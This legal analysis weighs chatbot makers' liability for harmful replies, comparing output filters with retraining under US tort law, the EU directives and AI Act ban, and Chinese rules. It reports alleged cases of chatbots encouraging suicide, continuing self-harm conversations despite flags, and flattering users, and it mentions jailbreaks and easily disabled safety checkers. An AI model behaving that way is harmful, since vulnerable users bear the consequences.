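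Now suppose the model could also help criminals shut down hospital computers, which raises the expected loss to $5 billion. The classifier prevents $4.75 billion of that loss and leaves $250 million. Retraining would prevent half of the remainder, or $125 million, for the same $10 million, so the company now has a duty to take both precautions.

The table adds the cost of the precautions to the remaining expected loss, assuming that retraining would also halve the loss if there were no filter.

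| Precautions | Total when the expected loss starts at $50m | Total when it starts at $5bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $5,000m |
| Filter only | $7.5m | $255m |
| Retraining only | $35m | $2,510m |
| Both | $16.25m | $140m |

Even in the $50 million case, retraining would be worth its cost if the company had no filter, because it would save $25 million. The company can skip retraining only because the filter stops at least 60% of the harm. In the $5 billion case, the filter would have to stop more than 99.6%. Even the 99% that Anthropic reported for one known way around Fable 5's safeguards would fall short.

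The burden also includes any harm a precaution does to users. In the $50 million case, reasonable care would no longer require the filter if its false refusals did more than $42.5 million of harm to people with legitimate questions. Retraining can harm users too, as with the extra factual errors that followed GPT-5's October 2025 update. The burden can also fall over time. Anthropic's latest classifiers need a small fraction of the computing power of its 2025 design, so a maker that could once have argued that such a filter was too expensive may no longer be able to.

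The quantities in Hand's formula can hardly ever be measured, as he conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), and judges generally tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. But the formula helps identify which facts are worth arguing about. It also leaves some injured people without compensation. If reasonable care required only the filter, a user hurt by a reply it missed cannot win by arguing that the company should have retrained the model.

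### What other companies do

A maker may argue that its safeguards are as good as its competitors'. Hand considered this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Hand's court still held the tug owner responsible, because a receiver was cheap and would have brought the warning. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

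Industry practice is still evidence of what is reasonable. If most large AI companies screen replies for weapons instructions, a company that doesn't will struggle to argue that screening is impractical. But adding a line to the system prompt is not necessarily an adequate fix just because companies commonly do it.

### Tests for a defective design

In a strict liability claim, the court judges the product rather than the maker's conduct. The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits, much as the Hand formula does. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, set out its version of the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under that version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The Restatement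 is not binding by itself, but many state courts follow it.

A claimant would struggle to specify an alternative set of weights. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no programmer writes the line of code that produces a particular reply, so a claimant cannot identify a faulty line and propose a corrected one. The article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. A claimant who argues that the maker should have trained the model differently may have to train another model to prove it.

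A claim based on a missing filter is much easier to prove. The claimant's expert can run the recorded conversation through an existing classifier and see whether it stops the harmful reply, without knowing why the model wrote it. McGuireWoods asks whether a "safer" design of such software would simply be a less effective one. For a filter, the expert can answer that by measuring the false-refusal rate. Filters attract makers because they are cheap and quick to install, which also makes it harder to justify leaving one out.

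Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, which asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, relies on this test. The Florida Supreme Court kept the test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to make every claimant prove an alternative design. In California, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) lets a claimant use either the consumer-expectations test or a risk-utility test. Under the risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI might therefore have to justify to a San Francisco jury why it didn't use a filter, whereas in many other states the claimant would have to prove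 that the filter was practicable.

California limits the consumer-expectations test to matters that people can judge from everyday experience. Most parents would expect a chatbot not to encourage a child's suicide, but few people have any expectation about how often a chemistry filter should fail. A jury would probably need expert evidence and the risk-utility test to decide whether a filter's failure rate made the product defective.

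A warning does not normally replace a safer design. Under the Restatement, a maker that can reasonably remove a danger from a product should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place, because users may not notice the warning, remember it or be in a fit state to follow it. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not excuse the missing dosage filter in the painkiller example. Some system-prompt changes also only add a warning, such as an instruction to end every answer about medicine with "check the packet". An instruction never to recommend more than the labelled dose makes the design safer, if the model follows it.

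Makers that sell models to other businesses may leave some safeguards to the customer. New York's highest court considered optional safety equipment in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), where a reversing bus injured a worker after the bus company had declined to buy the back-up alarm the manufacturer offered. The court ruled for the manufacturer because the buyer knew the buses well, knew the alarm was available and was in a good position to decide whether it needed one. A bank with its own security team might fit that description when it buys access to a model. A shop that quickly adds a chatbot to its website probably would not, so the model's maker would be safer leaving the filter on by default.

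### What *Garcia* decided about products

Strict liability applies only to products, and the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is one is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the order contains no finding about what happened.

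Lawyers have read the order differently. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests a general change in the law, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Conway's order decides that question, but narrowly. It holds that Character.AI is a product "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Chambers draws the same line between design and content.

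Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. She cited cases that refused to hold the makers of violent games strictly liable for the ideas in them. But she relied on a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product when an injured person claimed its design had distracted a driver. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

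The features on that list belong to the software around the model, except for the human mannerisms, which could come from training or from a prompt. A missing control in that software is therefore among the easiest things to call a product defect under *Garcia*. An output filter is a harder case than an age check because it blocks replies based on their content, so a maker could argue that a complaint about the filter is really about the model's words.

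The painkiller user would face this argument. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce. The user's lawyers should therefore focus more on the missing dosage check than on the false sentence.

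A negligence claim does not require the chatbot to be a product. Conway rejected the theory that the company had taken charge of Sewell as a hospital does a patient. But she accepted that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control, which gave them a duty to reduce it or see that others were protected. A company that can switch on a classifier within days would find it hard to deny that it can control the risk.

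The order also left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the point again with more evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) overstates the ruling by describing her as rejecting the First Amendment argument.

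Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, notes that Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer. Garcia alleged that Google supplied technology for the model and played a substantial part in building the model into the app. A company that supplies a model and leaves the safeguards to someone else could face a similar claim.

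The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and disclosed few of its terms. No jury decided whether the missing controls made the app defective or whether they would have saved Sewell, and Conway had refused to allow an early appeal of her ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope. The order is useful for drafting a complaint, but no other court has to follow it.

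### *Raine* and the flags that changed nothing

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The family says nothing then ended the conversations, alerted his parents or brought in a human reviewer. They also say OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material automatically.

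If this is right, OpenAI had built and paid for the classifier but had not connected it to anything that would have helped Adam. Apart from false alarms, the added burden of acting on the scores would have been fairly small. OpenAI could have limited false alarms by acting only on messages scored above 90%, and Adam's messages would still have triggered the safeguard 23 times. The flags would also help prove that the danger was foreseeable, even if no employee saw them.

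Besides damages, the family wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, automatically end conversations about self-harm methods, and alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI would also have to warn users clearly about psychological dependence and undergo quarterly audits by an independent monitor. It could do all of this without changing the model's weights. The most demanding request is for built-in refusals that no user can circumvent. No published filter or training method achieves that, so a judge who wanted an enforceable order would have to set a maximum failure rate.

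In the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before Adam Raine died. The family says OpenAI once told its models to refuse such conversations and later told them to stay engaged. The allegation concerns the model's training as well as its filters. It could also support punitive damages, which courts have awarded against makers that knew of a danger and sold the product anyway.

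OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also pleaded misuse, citing terms that require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

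The misuse defence looks weak, because misuse normally relieves a maker of liability only if it was unforeseeable, and teenagers often use websites without permission. A company that forbids users to get around its safeguards evidently expects some of them to try. If Adam's conduct was foreseeable, it could at most reduce the damages.

The causation defence is stronger. The family has to show that interrupting the conversation or sending an alert would probably have prevented the death of a boy who had been at risk for years. The 100 referrals support this defence because they suggest that Adam might have ignored another one. They are less helpful in defending the design, since a referral works much like a warning and the family is asking for safeguards that do not depend on a suicidal teenager following advice. They may even hurt OpenAI, because they suggest that ChatGPT could repeatedly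 detect the danger and still continue the conversation.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

*Raine* is now grouped with similar suits. In February 2026 the order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve suits before one judge. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told users how to harm themselves. By late July, Judge Ethan Schulman had about two dozen cases, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50. In August Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

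These orders organise the litigation without deciding whether OpenAI is liable. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 suits on 1 December and listed as a central question whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings. The court's title for the proceeding is an administrative label, and McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, read too much into it when they take it as a sign that judges are willing to accept product claims.

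The Los Angeles County Superior Court's 2023 ruling in *Social Media Cases* is a better guide. The judge held that the platforms were not products for this purpose but let the negligence claims continue, and in March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent. Schulman does not have to follow another trial judge, but the same approach would leave OpenAI facing a trial over whether it took reasonable care, and the families would lose the rule that requires the maker to justify its design.

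A filter would have been more useful in some of these cases than in others. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. A self-harm classifier would be unlikely to block a discussion of Greek philosophy. But the family also alleges that Mathias later asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it did not end the conversation. A classifier should recognise that question. For the earlier conversations, the family would need to argue for different training or a check that monitors a user's conversations over many weeks.

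Other claimants focus on the user's account and accuse OpenAI of negligent entrustment, a doctrine that courts have traditionally applied to people who lend a car or a gun to someone unfit to have it. In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the family of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says the company could have suspended or restricted the gunman's account. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would have more difficulty arguing this in the stalking case, *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which includes a similar claim, because it allegedly restored the man's account after its own software had deactivated it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have also sued the company.

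### A filter added after the injury

Adding a filter after an injury does not erase the maker's liability for that injury. The filter can still matter as evidence, although Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars using it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, partly because companies might delay repairs if juries could treat them as admissions of fault.

The exception for proving that a filter was feasible applies only if the maker disputes feasibility, so a careful maker will concede it and argue instead that the filter's benefit did not justify the false refusals. The maker also has to choose its witnesses well, because if an executive testifies that the product was as safe as anyone could make it, the judge may let the claimant bring up the new filter to contradict that.

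Rule 407 covers repairs, but many federal courts do not extend it to the investigation before them. A jury might therefore see OpenAI's published explanation of why it missed GPT-4o's flattery, even if the judge excluded evidence of the changes that followed. The rule also does not cover a safeguard that the maker installed before the claimant's injury, even if an earlier user's injury prompted it.

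California's rule is narrower. It bars evidence of later repairs when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability. The Raines could therefore show a jury the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, five months after Adam's death, as evidence that the earlier design was defective. If Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a service, they will lose the strict liability claim and, with it, this use of the evidence.

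The difference could lead to odd results in two suits over the same event. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The suit over her death is in state court, and the suit over his is in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead. Both include strict liability claims. The plaintiffs might be able to use a safeguard that OpenAI added later as proof of a defect in state court, but not in federal court.

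American law places only limited duties on a maker after a sale. Under the Restatement, the seller must warn existing customers if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify and reach people who are probably unaware of it, and the danger is serious enough to justify the effort. A chatbot company can easily reach its customers by putting a message on every account holder's screen. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall or the seller began one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. California goes further and lets a jury find a maker negligent for failing to recall or retrofit a product it has learned is dangerous.

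These limits developed for goods that leave the maker's control once they are sold. The maker of an online chatbot produces each reply on its own servers, so someone hurt in March can base a claim on the product as it was in March, without relying on a duty to fix a product already sold. The limits matter more for models with downloadable weights. The original maker may have to publish a warning about a dangerous model, but under the Restatement it would not normally have to try to recall every copy.

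### The new European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, removes much of the American uncertainty by treating software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. The new directive covers software used over the internet but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

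A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness or identify an alternative design. The court considers foreseeable uses, the needs of the people the product is meant for and the product's ability to keep learning. It must also consider relevant safety requirements, so a breach of the EU's AI Act could help prove a defect.

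Under the directive, the court judges most products for defects as of the date the maker put them on the market. If the maker keeps control afterwards, as chatbot companies do, the court uses the date that control ended. The maker therefore cannot argue that the chatbot met the standards of its launch day. It is liable if a later update within its control creates a defect, or if it fails to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. If a company learned in January that its dosage filter missed hourly doses and had not corrected it by June, it would have little defence against someone hurt in June. The directive does not specify whether the company should correct the filter or retrain the model.

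Under the directive, a court cannot find a product defective merely because a better version exists or comes out later, so a new filter is not enough to prove that the old design was defective. But the directive has no general ban on such evidence comparable to Rule 407, and it requires courts to consider safety recalls and similar interventions. A European claimant could therefore use a new filter as one piece of evidence, subject to national rules of procedure.

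The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of how often a filter failed. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

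Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court then presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help the lonely user, who cannot point to one reply that a classifier should have blocked. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, and good test results for the whole product would be the natural way to do it.

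A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence, and it would rarely protect a company from liability for a jailbreak that researchers had already published. The maker owes a victim just as much if an attacker exploited the defect, for instance by getting past a weak filter, but the victim's own carelessness may reduce the award.

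The directive does not fully settle how it applies to chatbot answers, because its introductory notes state that information is not a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot maker could argue that a wrong painkiller dose from its chatbot is like the newspaper's advice. The user could reply that a newspaper only prints advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated the dose and lacked a component to check it.

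A chatbot already on sale before the start date can still come under the new directive, which treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied at the time of the change. An update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A filter that only makes a chatbot safer probably does not count, so adding one in January 2027 to a chatbot launched in autumn 2026 might leave it under the 1985 directive. Replacing the underlying model is more likely to bring the chatbot under the new directive.

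## Statutory tests of adequate safeguards in the European Union and China

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), unlike the older Product Liability Directive, gives examples of safeguards, including both filters and training. It amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Users of Grok had made many such images at the start of the year. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and, according to the law firm Cooley, has no exemption for systems already on the market. China's rules are more specific, because they name retraining as a remedy and set pass marks for refusals.

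### Which systems the European ban covers

For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without explicit consent. It excludes cartoons and pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Software that edits a picture to put a stranger in an ordinary swimsuit may therefore break other laws but not this ban, and a filter that blocks every such edit does more than the ban requires.

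The law treats a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, differently from a deployer, which uses it. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material. Under the AI Act, the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents establish that purpose, so a company that advertises an app for digitally undressing strangers cannot use a filter as a defence.

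Most image generators have some other purpose, and the ban applies to them only under two conditions. The forbidden material must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training, abilities or features, without significant technical modification of the system. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent such material and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report.

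The word "reproducible" protects a maker whose system produced a single forbidden image that nobody can obtain again. But the law sets no minimum rate at which forbidden images must recur. If the same request yields one in every 200 attempts on average, someone who repeats it 200 times will probably get at least one, and a regulator could reasonably call that reproducible.

It is also unclear whether to judge reproducibility with the safeguards on or off. If they are on, misuse that a good filter blocks would not count as reproducible, and the company could argue that it never had a duty to correct the reported misuse. Judging the system with them off makes more sense, since the law deals with safeguards separately.

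On the most natural reading, a provider needs safeguards for both prevention and correction. A company with a strong filter could then still break the ban by ignoring reports of a way around the filter. The law sets no deadline for the correction, but a company would have a weak excuse if it waited weeks for a retrained model without adjusting its filter in the meantime.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026) seems too broad in saying that the ban also applies to private individuals. Someone who makes such an image of a neighbour at home would normally be liable under national criminal law instead.

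### What makes a safeguard adequate

Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the law, gives eight examples of safeguards. Two affect what the model learns: data cleaning, which removes unwanted material before training, and refusal training. The other six are safe prompt design and output controls, guardrails that check prompts in use, content filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for acting on reports. The recital does not rank the eight, and it introduces them with "could include", so a provider need not adopt them all. It also does not require retraining when a filter is enough.

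Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. Copying the industry's leaders is therefore not enough if their filters fail, which could easily happen. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, cites OpenAI's and Google's blocking of prompts for nude pictures of people as an existing safeguard, but adds that users can get round it.

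The recital is also more lenient than the article it explains. Suppose an image-editing tool receives 50,000 requests a month for forbidden pictures and its filter stops 99% of them. The filter greatly reduces the likelihood of such a picture, which might satisfy the recital. But the tool still produces 500 a month, and the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" them. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law but does not let them override its articles, so a maker that relied on the recital would take a risk.

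A maker might also struggle to identify the state of the art. Leading companies train their models to refuse and also filter the outputs. A regulator could conclude that a company with only a filter has fallen behind, even though the recital presents the measures as options. The company's best reply would be a test showing that its filter alone stops as much as its competitors' combined safeguards. The word "demonstrably" makes such results important in any case, because a company that has never measured its bypass rate can hardly demonstrate a reduction.

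The law has no equivalent measure for false refusals. Safeguards have to be "reasonable" for the particular system, so a maker has some room to argue that a stricter filter would block too many medical images or works of art. But this ban carries a large fine for letting too much through and no penalty for blocking too much, so the maker will probably choose a low threshold for blocking.

The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported a ban but worried about makers whose precautions fail. In April, while the ban was still a draft, the group's *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) argued that nobody can rule out jailbreaks completely. It proposed that the law exempt systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort, and hold anyone who removes a safeguard responsible for the result.

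Lawmakers accepted much of this, since a general-purpose system with adequate safeguards is legal even if someone occasionally defeats them. The final test is stricter on one point, though, because Recital 12 expects safeguards to withstand foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. A jailbreak that takes a week to write may involve considerable effort, but it is still only text, not a technical modification. Once it circulates on a forum, the system's maker can foresee its use and has to respond.

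Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also wanted protection in the model itself as well as in the handling of prompts, but the final law does not require both. The omission matters most for models that anyone can download.

### Open-source releases

The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but Alexandersson points out that the exemption does not extend to prohibited systems. The ban applies to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Alexandersson considers it uncertain whether the ban covers someone who distributes only a model's weights. It much more clearly covers a developer who adapts an open model for undressing people and offers it as a finished product.

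Many open releases include working software along with the weights, and their legal treatment could depend on the meaning of "significant technical modification". The 2022 public release of the image generator Stable Diffusion included a separate checker for sexual images that users could disable by editing a few lines of code. If such an edit counts as significant, a maker can satisfy the ban with a filter that almost anyone can remove. If it does not, the filter offers little legal protection, and the maker would need to clean the training data or change the weights in some other way.

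An edit that a beginner can copy from a forum does not seem significant in any ordinary sense. Retraining the model to produce nudity seems more significant, although small add-on files now let people use the results of someone else's retraining. Köver reports that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. That rule makes sense for a business that sells the altered version, but it does not settle how hard the original maker should have made it to alter the model.

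The duty to correct misuse is lighter for open releases. Recital 12 takes into account how the maker distributed the system and calls for closer monitoring only by providers that keep effective control, for instance through a website. Requiring a maker to repair every downloaded copy would amount to banning the release. AlgorithmWatch feared this result. According to Köver, it warned that liability for every conceivable misuse would hold back independent research and leave the market to a few large companies.

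However, many people use open models through someone else's website, where a filter would work. The research group AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and run them as web tools. Seven of the top nine undressed a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

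Stan reports the group's argument that a ban aimed at apps will miss these tools. The final wording seems broad enough to include them, because each is a working system whose output is easy to foresee and reproduce. It is harder to decide whether the provider is the volunteer who set up the tool, the company that trained the model or Hugging Face. A filter on the hosting site would protect the most people, whoever has the legal duty to install it.

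*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap that better filters cannot close. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the female members. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that place a link to an undressing tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. These pages generate nothing themselves, so they have no model to retrain or output to filter. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

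### Guidance and enforcement

Makers do not yet have final official guidance on these issues. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on 2 December, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The draft will complement the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which predate the new ban. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) says the older guidelines make providers responsible for not releasing a system that is reasonably likely to serve a prohibited purpose, and for guarding against foreseeable misuse. This supports a duty to install safeguards but does not specify how often they must work.

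National authorities will enforce most of the ban. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible when one company or corporate group has built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for some sectors. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can fine a company, make the company's promises legally binding, or order a system withdrawn or recalled. A company that offers a better filter could therefore be legally required to keep it. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, and the new law leaves their rights under national law intact.

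The maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, it is whichever is lower. An undressing app with annual sales of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. An order to leave the market would be a more serious threat to such a business, provided the authorities could enforce it. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside Europe.

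### What the Commission can require of the most capable models

The ban covers only sexual material, so it would not help the user who took too much painkiller or the lonely user. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover other dangers, but only very large ones. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and makers of these models must assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

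Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request mitigation measures from a maker when the Commission's evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also request that the maker restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A maker that does not comply with a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

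The Act does not define mitigation as a change to the weights. Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the maker, and if the maker offers suitable measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A maker might commit to keeping a biology classifier in place and reporting its bypass rate, and once that commitment was binding, it could no longer switch the classifier off at will.

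Restriction might mean limiting a model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. For a model that runs only on its maker's computers, withdrawal and recall are much the same, since the maker can end all use by switching the model off. The maker of a downloadable model could comply with a withdrawal but not fully with a recall.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up for the Commission and published in July 2025, gives more detail about acceptable mitigation. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

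The Code's examples of safety mitigations include several wrapper-level fixes, such as monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, widening access in stages as evidence accumulates, and giving other businesses tools to reduce the risk. They also include filtering the training data and training the model to refuse. Like recital 12, the Code does not rank these measures. It requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and further training, given how the company releases the model. An output filter could therefore meet the standard for a hosted model but is unlikely to meet it for a downloadable one.

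The Code sets no maximum bypass rate. Each company defines the levels of risk it considers acceptable, explains its reasons, and leaves a safety margin for error. If the remaining risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or else withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. Companies can therefore adapt the standard to dangers that nobody has measured well, but they also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's review.

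A company that signs the Code can rely on it to help demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but the Commission could still find that a particular filter was too weak. Such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, according to recital 41 of the European Union's amending law.

### Corrective training in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, are more specific about remedies than either European text. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem through measures such as "model optimisation training" and report it to the authorities.

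Under the Chinese text, blocking the output and correcting its source are separate duties, so a provider that only adds a filter may not comply. However, the text names training only as an example of a corrective measure, so a provider could argue that a better classifier or a new system prompt also corrects the problem. This argument is plausible when a prompt caused the fault, as in the Grok incidents of 2025, but less plausible when the model still generates the same illegal answer and the filter blocks it.

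The April 2023 draft was much stricter. Besides filtering, it required providers to use training or similar methods, within three months, to prevent the content from being generated again. The final version has neither the deadline nor the explicit requirement to prevent a repeat. Three months is long enough for a round of retraining like OpenAI's October 2025 update, but no published training method could guarantee that the content would not be generated again.

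Article 14 also expressly requires providers to warn users who break the law with the service, limit their functions or suspend them, keep records and report to the authorities. American law does not clearly impose such a duty to report, which is the main point in dispute in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The duty considerably weakens users' privacy, especially in a country where political speech can be illegal.

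The numerical thresholds are in a national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect in November 2025 and builds on a 2024 technical document. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding by itself. But many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, and the standard sets out what the assessment should cover. A company that misses the thresholds may therefore be unable to enter the market.

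The tests use three banks of questions. The first is a general bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The second has at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The third has at least 500 legitimate questions about sensitive subjects such as history, religion and ethnicity, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300.

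The 2024 document also calls for both safeguards outside the model and changes to its weights. Providers should check users' messages with keywords or classifiers, and suspend anyone who enters illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day. When monitoring reveals a safety problem, providers should deal with it promptly and improve the model through further training.

The table compares the European and Chinese rules.

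| Rule | Fixes around the model | Changes through training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Prompt guardrails, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection | Data cleaning, refusal training | Reliable prevention, with no percentage |
| EU Code of Practice | Input and output filters, monitoring, vetted access | Data filtering, training to refuse | A risk level that the company sets and justifies |
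| China's Article 14 | Stopping and removing illegal content | Corrective training, as an example | Correction of the problem, with no percentage |
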